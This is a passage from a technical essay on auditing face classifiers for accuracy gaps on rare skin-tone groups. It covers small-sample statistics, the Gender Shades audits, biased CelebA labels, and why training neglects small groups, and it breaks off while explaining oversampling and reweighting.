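Given the results in the last row, the model could be nearly perfect on the rare group or wrong more than half the time. Suppose it scores 95 percent on everyone else, a figure accurate to about a point because it comes from so many people. The observed gap is then five points, but the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 50. Even if the rare group had also scored 95 percent, with the same correlation, its interval would have reached down to about 50 percent. A test on five people can therefore miss a large gap, so a finding of "no significant difference" provides almost no reassurance.

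More photographs of the same five people would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of photographs of one person provides no more information than two independent images. Anglin calculates that estimating an accuracy of 90 percent to within 5 points requires about 145 independent cases, which means 145 people with one photograph each or about 76 people with 20 each. Detecting a drop from 95 to 90 percent four times out of five would require about 185 people with one photograph each. All of CelebA, including the training images, has only about 50 people in a group of this size.

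Auditors who prefer simulation to formulas can use the bootstrap. They draw people at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recompute the accuracy. They do this at least a thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. If they draw single images instead of people, the interval will again be too narrow. The bootstrap can only resample people already in the test set, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that it is unreliable for extremely small samples. Anglin improves it by adding an imaginary person with one right and one wrong answer.

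The problem is worse in face recognition because each photograph is used in many comparisons. In *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) simulated two equally accurate algorithms on 50 people with five images each, which gives more than 30,000 comparisons between different people from only 250 images. Confidence intervals that ignored the shared images could make one algorithm look worse than the other. Fogliato and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals adjusted for this sharing.

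### Gender Shades and the use of an outside test

CelebA's test images come from the same collection as its training images, with similar lighting, make-up and labelling, so a model can do well on them for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. A test set from another source removes this advantage and can also include more people with skin tones that are rare in CelebA. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) introduced the best-known one, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains 1,270 portraits. Amini and colleagues later used it to test their face detector.

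The official portraits come from the parliaments of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the final Fitzpatrick skin types. Darker-skinned women (types IV to VI) make up 21.3 percent of the portraits, or about 270 people, compared with 4.4 percent in IJB-A, a US government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse. The test counts each person once, so the clustering problem above does not arise.

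In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran three commercial gender classifiers on the portraits. Gender classification is a form of attribute classification. These were the error rates:

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

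The paper defines these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of a service's "female" or "male" answers that were wrong. But the paper's totals only add up if each rate is the share of people in that group whom the service misclassified. For example, IBM's error rates for darker-skinned women and darker-skinned men then combine to the 22.4 percent that the paper gives for all darker-skinned people.

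These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The Wilson interval for Microsoft's error rate on darker women is about 16 to 26 percent, while the upper limit for lighter men is 1 percent.

Picture quality was a more serious worry because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using only the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting. The three services still misclassified 24 to 36 percent of the darker women and none of the lighter women. The sample included only about 27 lighter women, so the true error rate for that group could be as high as 12 percent, still well below the rates for darker women.

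*Gender Shades* is weaker evidence about rare tones and the causes of poor performance on them. Its main results again combine all darker skin tones into one group, so they don't show how the services did on the darkest skin. The study established that the services did poorly on darker-skinned women, but not whether a shortage of such women in the training data was the reason, because none of the companies said what data they had trained on.

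Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the services in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions, and error rates on darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, did much worse than the best of the three, getting 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker women wrong, respectively. Microsoft's gap between its best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5, so the earlier failures were not a fixed limit of the technology. IBM and Microsoft credited better data, but neither disclosed enough to separate its effect from that of other changes. The companies could also have tuned their systems to this benchmark, since the 2018 paper explained how to rebuild it.

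IBM's results also show how much an error rate depends on which answers are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker women on its own copy of the benchmark, but the re-audit found 17.0 percent. IBM had counted only answers that its service gave with more than 99 percent confidence. Both audits counted every answer the service gave, although the re-audit left out faces that a service failed to detect. An auditor should report the share of unanswered faces in each group alongside the error rate, because a system could otherwise improve its score by giving no answer for difficult faces.

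### Whether skin tone itself causes the gap

Darker-skinned women in these portraits differ from lighter-skinned women in more than skin colour. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tried to find out which difference affected accuracy. Nearly all the researchers worked at IBM, and the main system they tested was IBM's own. They rebuilt the benchmark with 1,204 portraits. On these, IBM's updated service classified gender correctly for 82.5 percent of dark-skinned women and at least 98.5 percent of every other group.

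They then changed the brightness of the skin and left the rest of each face alone. One method shifted all the skin pixels by the same amount. A slower, more realistic method reshaped the whole distribution of brightness to match another person's skin. Lightening the 212 dark-skinned women corrected the service's answer for five with the simple method and nine with the realistic one. Darkening 296 light-skinned women introduced no errors with the simple method and two with the realistic one. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

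"Minimal" slightly understates the effect, because the service had misclassified only about 35 of the dark-skinned women, and nine corrections are about a quarter of those errors. The realistic method also moved the average score slightly towards "female", and the confidence interval for that shift just excludes zero. Brightness seems to matter somewhat, but most of the gap must come from something else.

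Hair length was an obvious possible explanation for the gap. The service was right on 75 percent of dark-skinned women with short hair and 92 percent of those with long hair. Short hair was also more common among the dark-skinned women, at 72 percent compared with 46 percent of the light-skinned women. These figures suggest that giving both groups the same mix of hair lengths would close about 4 points of a 15-point gap, though this estimate is rough because the paper's figures by hair length don't quite match its overall accuracies. Muthukumar and colleagues also trained classifiers on CelebA faces with the hair cropped out, and the gap remained. With one set of features, accuracy was 66 percent for dark-skinned women and 81 percent for light-skinned women.

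To see what a classifier relies on, the researchers trained a small network on CelebA and looked for the smallest part of each face that would still produce the same answer. For women, it was mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up. The shape of the lips and cheekbones differs on average between women of European and African descent, and celebrities wear more make-up than most people. On the parliamentarians, the network was right for 70.5 percent of dark-skinned women and 86.8 percent of light-skinned women, a gap of about 16 points. For men, the figures were 95.7 and 97.5 percent, a gap of about 2 points.

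The brightness experiment does not rule out scarcity as the cause, because it tests only whether the colour of a face changes a trained model's output. If the training data contain few Black women, they also contain few examples of their face shapes and hairstyles, and brightening a test photograph does not change that. The experiment is evidence against the easy fix of darkening photographs of light-skinned celebrities, which would add darker skin to the training data without adding the missing face shapes and hairstyles.

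### Biased labels and scarce faces

A parliamentarian's name and title are usually enough to confirm a gender label, but nothing comparable can confirm CelebA's "Attractive" label. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) chose it as an example of a biased label in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* and studied how a model reproduces it across skin tones.

They took 84,602 CelebA images of women and estimated each woman's skin colour with a proprietary program designed to approximate readings from a measuring device. They then trained ResNet18, a standard image network, to predict "Attractive", using five-fold cross-validation: they trained on four-fifths of the images, predicted the rest, and rotated until every image had a prediction. For each group they computed

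share of the group predicted "attractive" − share of all women predicted "attractive"

and did the same with the original labels. On average, the darker the skin, the less often the annotators had called a woman attractive. The model exaggerated this. For the darkest tones, with a lightness (L*) below 43, its predictions fell significantly further below the average than the labels did.

The choice of groups decided what was visible. When Shilova and colleagues divided the women by the usual ITA cut-offs for the six Fitzpatrick types, some groups had such wide confidence intervals that comparing them meant little. A single cut at a lightness of 60 was worse still, since both halves came out close to the average and the model looked fair. Their own method, FairGroups, tries every set of cut-offs on a grid and keeps the one that makes the groups differ most, weighted by size. For two groups,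 it maximises

π(1 − π) × gap²

where π is the share of images in one of the groups. This protects against chasing noise in tiny groups, but it works against rare tones. A group with 0.5 percent of the images would need a gap about seven times as large as that between two equal halves to get the same score. FairGroups is therefore good at finding where along the skin-tone range a broad bias starts, and would probably merge a very rare tone with its neighbours.

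Shilova and colleagues also used the groups to adjust the model's scores after training. They measured how strongly predictions depended on skin tone, with zero meaning no dependence. This measure fell from 0.126 to 0.039 with FairGroups, but only to 0.095 with the Fitzpatrick groups. Accuracy fell from 79.3 to 78.1 percent, but "accuracy" here means agreement with biased labels, so some of that loss may be an improvement. The adjustment requires data on each person's skin tone when the system is in use.

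The intervals in this study are probably too narrow because they treat the images as independent. At CelebA's average of twenty images per person, the 84,602 images show only about 4,000 women. If the correlation within each woman's images were 0.5, the intervals should be about three times as wide. Shilova and colleagues balanced the five folds by lightness but do not mention keeping each woman's images in the same fold, so the model may have trained on other photographs of the women it was tested on. The amplification result concerns how often the model predicts "attractive" and does not show that it makes more errors on dark-skinned women.

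A model can amplify the annotators' bias whether it has a thousand images or a million. Suppose annotators call 30 percent of a group attractive, and the model cannot tell which 30 percent. Its most accurate strategy is to answer "no" every time, so it would call none of them attractive. Collecting more images with the same kind of labels would teach the model the annotators' bias more precisely, and oversampling the existing images would repeat it.

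Biased or careless labels can also create an apparent gap in accuracy. If annotators mislabel 10 percent of smiles and non-smiles on dark faces, perhaps because the pictures are underexposed, and 2 percent on light faces, a perfect smile classifier will score 90 percent on one group and 98 percent on the other. Labels can also hide a gap, because a model that copies the annotators' prejudice exactly will score 100 percent on every group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* argues more generally that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real-world disparities, and advises auditors to state what they assume about the causes.

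An auditor can separate the two problems by experiment. The cheapest step is to have several new raters relabel the rare group's test images, along with a similar number from a common group, without seeing the old labels or the model's answers. If the gap is smaller when measured against the new labels, part of it came from the old ones. A label like "Attractive" may have no right answer, so the sensible course is to stop using it.

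To test whether scarcity causes the errors, the auditor can train the model several times, with a quarter, half and all of the rare group's training people, and measure the errors on a fixed test set of other people from that group. If the errors keep falling as people are added, this suggests that adding more would help. If they level off well above the common group's rate, bad labels or poor pictures become more likely explanations. The auditor can also cut a common group down to the same number of people as the rare group and retrain. If the model still does well on the common group, small numbers alone cannot explain its failure on the rare one. These comparisons need a test set with far more than five people from the rare group.

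## Why training neglects a group under one percent, and whether it is unlearnable

If a smile classifier does much worse on faces with very dark skin, and relabeling the images does not close the gap, scarcity is a likely cause. Oversampling can then help only if the model could have learned more from the few such faces in its training data.

### How a small share weakens the training signal

Most small training batches contain nobody from a group under one percent. If the group has a share p of the data and each batch has B images, then

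chance that a batch includes the group = 1 − (1 − p)^B

If a group makes up 0.5 percent of the dataset, a random batch of 64 images has a 27 percent chance of including at least one image from that group. With 256 images per batch, the chance rises to 72 percent, but each image then counts for only 1/256 of the batch.

For every image in the batch, the training program computes a gradient, which is the change to the model's settings that would reduce the error on that image fastest. It averages the gradients and takes a small step in that direction. A single dark face in a batch of 64 contributes one 64th of the average, and if the next three batches contain no dark faces, the group has no influence on those steps. This does no harm when all faces require the same change. If the model is learning to spot raised corners of the mouth, what it learns from light faces also works on dark ones.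 The rare group is at a disadvantage when its faces require a different change, for instance if the mouth has less contrast with the surrounding skin.

The rare group's disadvantage shrinks as training continues, because gradients are large when the model is badly wrong and close to zero when it is right and confident. Suppose the average loss has fallen to 0.01 on the common groups but is still 2 on a group with 0.5 percent of the images. The rare group then contributes 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 to the total loss and the common groups contribute 0.995 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01, so about half of the remaining loss comes from one image in 200.

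Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured this on handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500, or 0.9 percent of the 54,649 images that remained. Early in training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the other digits. After ten passes through the data, the gradients for all digits had lengths below 1. With standard training, the finished model correctly classified 97 percent of the 8s and 99 percent of the other digits.

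Digits are much easier to classify than faces, though, and the model in that experiment had no easy rule to learn that worked for the common digits but failed on the 8s. Face datasets often do contain such rules.

### Blond men, a rare group that researchers have measured

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label for most training images but isn't what the label means. The best-studied case in CelebA involves blond men. They are not a skin-tone group, and results for them apply only partly to rare skin tones. But CelebA labels both hair colour and sex, so researchers can count errors on blond men directly, which they cannot do for very dark skin.

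Blond women make up 14 percent of CelebA's training images and blond men 0.85 percent, according to *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020). About 94 percent of the blond people are therefore women, so a classifier can use a female face as evidence of blond hair. For men, it can achieve high accuracy by never predicting blond. The paper's error rates imply that only 2.3 percent of the men in the test set are blond, so this rule would be right for nearly 98 percent of them. The paper's hair-colour classifier was wrong on 2.4 percent of men, no better than that rule, and it missed 63 percent of the blond ones.

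In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues used the same task to investigate why training neglects small groups. They divided CelebA into four groups by hair colour and sex. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, to tell blond from dark hair, and measured its accuracy on the group where it did worst.

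With standard training, the network classified 94.8 percent of all test images correctly, but only 41.1 percent of those in the worst group, blond men. It was right on 99.9 percent of that group's training images. It had fitted those images one by one, presumably from details peculiar to each photograph, without learning to recognise blond hair reliably on new men. Large networks can do this because they have far more parameters than there are training images.

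Sagawa and colleagues then changed two things. One was the objective. Instead of the average loss over all images, the network minimised the loss of the group that was doing worst:

θ* = arg min over θ of [ the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss on g ]

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps a weight for each group. After each batch, it raises the weights of groups with high losses, so that images from those groups change the model's parameters more. The researchers also used regularisation to keep the network from fitting its training images perfectly. They either penalised large parameter values much more strongly or stopped training early.

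| Regularisation | What training minimised | All test images | Worst group, training images | Worst group, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Average loss | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Usual | Worst group's loss | 94.7% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | Average loss | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Strong penalty | Worst group's loss | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Average loss | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
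| Early stopping | Worst group's loss | 91.8% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Combining the new objective with the strong penalty raised accuracy on the worst group to 87 or 88 percent and lowered average accuracy by one to three points. Neither change worked alone. The new objective made no difference under the usual settings, because a network that gets every training image right has almost no loss left in any group. The strong penalty alone made results slightly worse. The network could no longer memorise every image, and accuracy fell on blond men because they barely affect the average.

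With the average loss, accuracy on the worst group rose by 86 points on training images between the early stop and the end of training, but by only 16 points on test images (rows for early stopping and usual regularisation).

A further refinement adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's number of training images and C is a tuned constant. This term is C/37 for blond men and about C/150 for blond women, so training gives more weight to small groups, where the gap between training and test accuracy tends to be larger. The refinement raised the worst group's accuracy from 86.7 to 87.8 percent, a difference too small to mean much. The error rates in the paper by Hooker and colleagues imply that the test set has only about 180 images of blond men, some of them probably of the same man. The difference between 41 and 87 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

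Faces with a rare skin tone may be easier or harder to learn than blond men. A model can use skin tone as a shortcut only if the label correlates with it, as "Attractive" does and blond hair surely does. The correlation is probably weak for "Smiling", so a model has less reason to rely on skin tone. But blond hair looks much the same on men and women, while face shape and hairstyle can vary with skin tone, as in Muthukumar and colleagues' portraits. Features learned from common faces may therefore work less well on dark faces.

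### When memorising is the only way to learn

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model cannot learn some rare cases without memorising them. He treats a dataset as a mixture of many small subpopulations, such as one kind of bird photographed from one angle. A few are common, but there is a long tail of rare ones, many of which will appear exactly once in any given dataset.

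Suppose CelebA contained a single picture of a dark-skinned woman with grey hair under stage lights. If nothing else in the data reveals her label, the model has to memorise it or get it wrong. Memorising it gains nothing if she is an outlier and no similar case appears again, but it helps if she belongs to a subpopulation that makes up about one image in 160,000, because the model will then meet others like her. One picture isn't enough to tell which is true. There are so many subpopulations of about this size that ignoring them all would reduce accuracy considerably, so the best policy is to memorise every one-off example, including the outliers.

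Feldman turns this into an inequality:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off images the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected share of future data from a subpopulation seen once. His example has 50,000 images and 50,000 subpopulations, whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17 percent of the images are the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

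He also defines memorisation precisely. For a training image i,

memorisation of i = (chance of getting i right after training with it) − (chance of getting i right after training without it)

A value near 1 means that the model labels an image correctly only because that image was in its training set. Feldman reports that he and Chiyuan Zhang later estimated this value for images in several standard datasets. Removing the memorised images from training reduced test accuracy significantly. They also found many pairs of unusual, similar-looking images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the model labelled the test image correctly only if it had trained on the other.

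The argument holds only if the label cannot be worked out from the other images and memorising one image changes the model's answers on others like it. The first condition may often fail for smiles, since a model can learn them from common faces. The second mostly failed for blond men, because the network memorised nearly all of those it trained on and still missed most new ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, supports the theory but says it is unclear how far it extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

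### How error falls as a group grows

Feldman's argument concerns groups with one image or a handful. For larger ones, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for a group's error:

error on group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training images from the group and n is the number from all groups. The other letters are constants estimated from the data for each group, and p and τ are unrelated to the same letters above. The first term falls as the group grows, and the second falls as the whole dataset grows, whichever groups the added images come from. The constant δ is the error that no amount of data would remove.

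A simple case shows why there are two terms. Suppose a quantity depends on some features in the same way for everyone, except that each group has its own starting level. Everyone's data helps to estimate the shared part, but only a group's own data can be used to estimate its starting level. If groups make no difference to the task, σ is zero, and a rare group gains as much from other people's pictures as from its own.

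One of the five datasets in the paper has pictures of animals and vehicles, and the task is to say whether the subject moves by air or by land. For animals, Rolf and colleagues estimated σ at 1.9, p at 0.47, τ at practically zero and δ at 0.0011. With 1,000 animal pictures in training, the formula gives

1.9² × 1,000^(−0.47) + 0.0011 = 3.61 × 0.0389 + 0.0011 ≈ 0.14

or an error rate of about 14 percent. With 2,000 animal pictures it is about 10 percent, and with 10,000 about 5 percent. Every doubling removes a little over a quarter of the error, and halving the error takes more than four times as many pictures. Since τ is practically zero, adding vehicle pictures does nothing for animals.

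In models that predicted income from census data or ratings from book reviews, by contrast, the total number of examples mattered more than the number from the group. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking the estimates literally, because quite different constants can fit the same results. The animal curve is also based on runs with at least 500 pictures from the group, so it cannot predict what happens with 50, and applying it to a skin-tone group would be a mistake.

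The formula does answer one common defence of neglect, which is that a group with little effect on average accuracy deserves little data. If the constants are the same for every group and the total size of the dataset is fixed, the lowest average error comes from giving each group a share proportional to

(its share of the population)^(1/(p + 1))

With p at 0.47, a group that makes up 0.5 percent of the population should get about 2.7 percent of the training images. The first extra images of a small group reduce its error so much that they lower the average error across the whole population more than the same number of images of a large group would.

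### Privacy and compression make it worse

Differential privacy is one of the training choices that limit a model's ability to fit rare images, though it seems unrelated to fairness. It guarantees that no single training image can have much effect on the finished model, and developers use it to stop a model from leaking facts about the people it trained on. In the usual method, the training program shortens each image's gradient if it is longer than a fixed limit, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the model.

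Larger gradients let a rare group catch up, and limiting their length removes that advantage. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment with the 500 eights, gradients for 8s still had a length of about 110 after 60 passes under private training, compared with about 11 for common digits. A limit of 1 cuts both to the same length, and the noise can then overwhelm the few gradients from 8s. Accuracy fell from 97 to 77 percent on 8s, but only from 99 to 98 percent on 2s. Shortening alone or noise alone left accuracy on 8s at 93 percent, so most of the damage came from the combination.

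Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a gender classifier on 29,500 faces with lighter skin and 500 with darker skin, so the darker group was 1.7 percent of the data. Private training reduced accuracy more on the darker faces, but this result is weaker evidence than the digit experiment. The lighter and darker faces came from different datasets, so differences in the photographs may have contributed to the gap. The lighter faces had an ITA above 80°, which is so extreme that overexposure probably produced some of the readings. And if the test set had the same proportions, as they report, only about 83 of its 5,000 faces had darker skin.

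Private training often harms small groups, but not always. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives the harm mathematically for small networks and traces it to differences between groups in the strength of their useful features, how much private training shortens their gradients, and their share of the data. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that on two tables of personal data, private training did not always harm the minority group more than the majority. An engineer who needs privacy should therefore measure the rare group's errors with and without private training.

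Compression is another such choice. Developers often prune a network to fit it on a phone, which means setting most of its weights to zero. Hooker and colleagues pruned 95 percent of their hair-colour classifier, and overall accuracy fell only from 94.7 to 93.4 percent. They conclude that compression preserves average accuracy by giving up accuracy on rare groups. Their main evidence is that false "blond" answers rose by 50 percent for men and only 6 percent for women.

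That evidence is weaker than it sounds. False "blond" answers for men are mistakes about men with dark hair, who are a large group. The mistakes about blond men are the missed blonds, and these show no extra harm:

| Error | Before pruning | After pruning 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired men called blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Dark-haired women called blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% |
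| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% |

Blond women lost more accuracy than blond men, perhaps because accuracy on the men was already so low. Comparing individual images gives better evidence for Hooker and colleagues' conclusion. They trained 30 networks at each level of compression and picked out the images for which the most common answer changed. Rare CelebA attributes were over-represented among these images. Uncompressed networks classified only about half of them correctly, so they were hard cases even before compression. Finding them requires no labels for skin tone or sex, which makes this an easy way for an auditor to choose pictures to check by hand. Storing the network's numbers with 8 bits each, a milder form of compression, changed the most common answer for about 400 images, compared with about 5,000 after 95 percent pruning.

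*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), a later study of pruning on CelebA, measures bias for attributes including "Pale Skin", but that label cannot single out dark skin.

### Three meanings of "unlearnable"

People who call a rare group unlearnable may mean that the data contain too little information about it, that standard training fails to use the information they do contain, or that nobody has shown that the model learned anything about the group. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

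#### Too little information in the data

One success is enough to refute the claim that a group is unlearnable, since a method that does well on new members of the group must have got the information from somewhere. By this test, blond men are clearly learnable. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports worst-group accuracy of 47.7 percent for standard training and 89.3 percent for Group DRO with the same training images. The 500 eights are learnable too. A failure proves much less, because a better method might still succeed.

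Besides the 1,387 training images of blond men, pretraining and validation data helped networks classify this group. Researchers had usually trained the networks on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, before training them on CelebA. They also tuned their methods on a validation set with enough blond men to measure the worst group's accuracy. Five people from a skin-tone group are too few for that measurement, so even the best method may be hard to tune correctly.

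Sometimes the data do contain too little information to learn from. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of 8s from 500 to 50, accuracy fell noticeably even without differentially private training. For face recognition, the faces of 40 dark-skinned people may not show enough of the ways in which other dark-skinned people's faces differ, and results on hair colour can't settle whether they do.

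#### Information that standard training leaves unused

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, provide the most direct evidence that networks learn more than they use. A classifier's earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and its last layer adds these up with different weights to reach an answer. Their method has three steps:

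1. Train the network in the standard way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of images in which all groups are the same size.

Researchers made the artificial dataset Waterbirds by pasting water birds mostly onto pictures of water and land birds mostly onto pictures of land. They trained one network without any birds on the "wrong" background, and it was right 38.4 percent of the time on the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94 percent, almost as good as the 95.5 percent of a network trained only on birds against grey. The first network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

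Prior training on ImageNet may have helped there, so the researchers also tested networks trained from scratch. They stacked two small pictures in each image, with an easy clue in the top half and a hard one in the bottom half. When the easy clue was right for 95 or 99 percent of the training images, a new last layer could recover the hard clue almost perfectly, so even a one percent minority was enough for the network to learn it. When the easy clue was always right, leaving no minority, and the hard one was difficult enough (telling cars from trucks), a new last layer could not recover the hard clue.

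On CelebA, Jo and colleagues report 80.7 percent accuracy on the worst group, blond men, after retraining the last layer on the original training images. This closes about four-fifths of the gap between standard training and Group DRO, so most of the failure on this group lay in how the network combined features it already had. Kirichenko and colleagues found that fresh images work significantly better for this step than the original training images, which the network may have memorised. Needing fresh images is a serious drawback for a group of 50 people, because anyone set aside for retraining the last layer can't be used to train the earlier ones.

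Retraining the last layer cannot add features that the earlier layers never learned. If those layers do not separate mouth from skin in dark, underexposed pictures, reweighting their output will not fix the smile classifier. The method also suits attribute classification better than recognition, because a recognition system compares features directly and has no final layer of labels to correct.

#### A test that cannot tell

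A test on only five people can't show that a model has learned a group or that the group is unlearnable. For blond men, the difference between methods was large enough to detect with 180 images, but detecting a gap of 5 or 10 points for a rare skin tone would require a larger test.

### Whether one percent is a threshold

A group's weight in the average loss falls smoothly with its share, as does its chance of appearing in a batch, so one percent is not a mathematical threshold. In Feldman's theory, the frequency that matters is about one divided by the number of images, which is 0.0006 percent for CelebA's training set. Rolf and colleagues saw overall error rise sharply when a group became too small, but in their two image datasets this happened at about 10 and 20 percent.

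The number of images is a better guide than the percentage to whether a model can learn a group. One percent of 10,000 images is 100, while one percent of ten million is 100,000. The digit experiments tested 500 eights and 50 eights, and the results clearly differed even though both were under one percent of the data. The percentage still matters somewhat, because it affects how well a shortcut works. If CelebA had the same 1,387 blond men but only 1,387 blond women, being a man would no longer be strong evidence of dark hair.

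Very few examples of a group can be enough if the group does not need separate treatment. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied the share of different groups from 0 to 100 percent in training sets of fixed size, using chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments and coloured digits. For some groups, such as older patients in the X-ray data, accuracy was the same whether the training set contained only that group or nobody from it. For others, leaving the group out lowered accuracy by almost 10 percent. Neither how rare a group had been in earlier training nor how badly the model had done on it predicted whether leaving it out would lower accuracy.

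What did predict it was how differently the network represented the groups. Alloula and colleagues took the features just before the last layer and compared two groups with the same label, for instance older and younger patients who both had the disease. They measured the distance between the groups on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If that distance is at most ε, and one retrains only the last layer with a different mix of groups, then

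change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

When ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix can't move the group's accuracy by more than 4 points. Experiments that retrained the whole network showed the same pattern, although the formula isn't guaranteed to hold in that case.

An engineer could apply this to smiling faces with light and dark skin. If a network represents them almost identically, adding more dark faces will probably help little, but if it separates them clearly, the group needs its own data. None of the experiments used faces, though, and most changed group shares in steps of ten percentage points, which is coarse for a group under one percent. The distance between the two groups' representations is also hard to estimate from few images, and the estimate tends to be too high. Alloula and colleagues add that a result for broad groups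 may not hold for the smaller groups inside them. For example, changing the share of "darker" faces could have no effect on a model's performance even if the model needs more of the very darkest faces.

A rare group needs varied examples as well as enough of them. Jo and colleagues trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's score fell from 89.3 percent in the ordinary test to 59.8 percent, and the score for retraining the last layer fell from 80.7 to 50.3 percent. Their own method, which also prepares the model for faces somewhat different from those in each group, scored 72.1 percent. Some of the drop may occur because men with glasses are harder to classify whatever the training data. Still, the methods that seemed to handle the rare group worked well only for the kinds of blond men they had been trained on.

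A skin-tone group that makes up 0.5 percent of CelebA has only about 40 people to train on, which leaves little room for variety. If one person in twenty wears glasses, a group that size would include about two people with glasses on average, and about one such group in eight would include none.

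## How to oversample a rare skin tone, and what it has gained

Oversampling cannot add variety to a group of 40 people, but engineers often try it first because it is easy to implement. It needs no new photographs or model. Once each training image has a group label, a few lines of code can change how often the training program draws it.

### The sampling probability

In standard training, the program shuffles the images and uses each one once per epoch, which is one pass through the data. With oversampling, it draws images at random and puts each one back, so the same image can come up several times in an epoch. Every image has a weight that depends on its group:

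chance of drawing an image = (its weight) ÷ (sum of the weights of all training images)

To give a group of n images a share s of the draws, the engineer sets each image's weight to s/n. Each image then appears N × s/n times on average in an epoch of N draws.

Suppose a training set has 160,000 images, 800 of them (0.5 percent) from the rare group, and the engineer wants that group to make up 10 percent of the draws. Each rare image comes up 160,000 × 0.1/800 = 20 times per epoch, and each other image 160,000 × 0.9/159,200 ≈ 0.9 times. After 50 epochs, the model has trained on each rare image about 1,000 times and each other image about 45 times. If the rare group has 20 photographs per person, its 800 images show only 40 people, and the model has trained on images of each person about 20,000 times.

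Before oversampling, nearly three in four batches of 64 images contained nobody from the group. With oversampling, a batch contains six images of people from the group on average, and only about one batch in 850 has none.

| Target share | Draws of each rare image per epoch | After 50 epochs | Draws of each other image per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (no oversampling) | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 2.7% | 5.4 | 270 | 0.98 |
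| 10% | 20 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 100 | 5,000 | 0.5 |

The second row is the share that Rolf and colleagues' formula gave for a group of this size, using their constants for animal pictures. The formula assumes new photographs, which help more than copies, so it doesn't show how often to repeat existing ones. At the other extreme, *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), a study of heart scans, drew Black and White subjects equally often in every batch. For a group at 0.5 percent, that would mean drawing each image 100 times per epoch.

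Nguyen, in *Bias in CelebA*, tried intermediate targets for a classifier that tells men from women. The rare groups were blond men and grey-haired women, and Nguyen copied their images until each group made up 5, 10 or 15 percent of the images of its sex. Copying grey-haired women up to 15 percent lowered the error rate for most groups but raised it for grey-haired men. Oversampling can therefore help a rare group while raising another group's error rate, so an engineer should check every group's errors before settling on a target.

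The usual way to pick the target share is to try several on the validation set. With only five people from the rare group in that set, it is safer to fix one or two moderate targets in advance.

### Reweighting and undersampling

Reweighting samples images as usual but multiplies each image's loss by a factor. In the example, the factor is 0.1/0.005 = 20 for rare images and 0.9/0.995 ≈ 0.9 for the others. On average, this changes the model's parameters in the same direction as oversampling, because counting an image's loss twenty times gives it the same total weight as drawing it twenty times.

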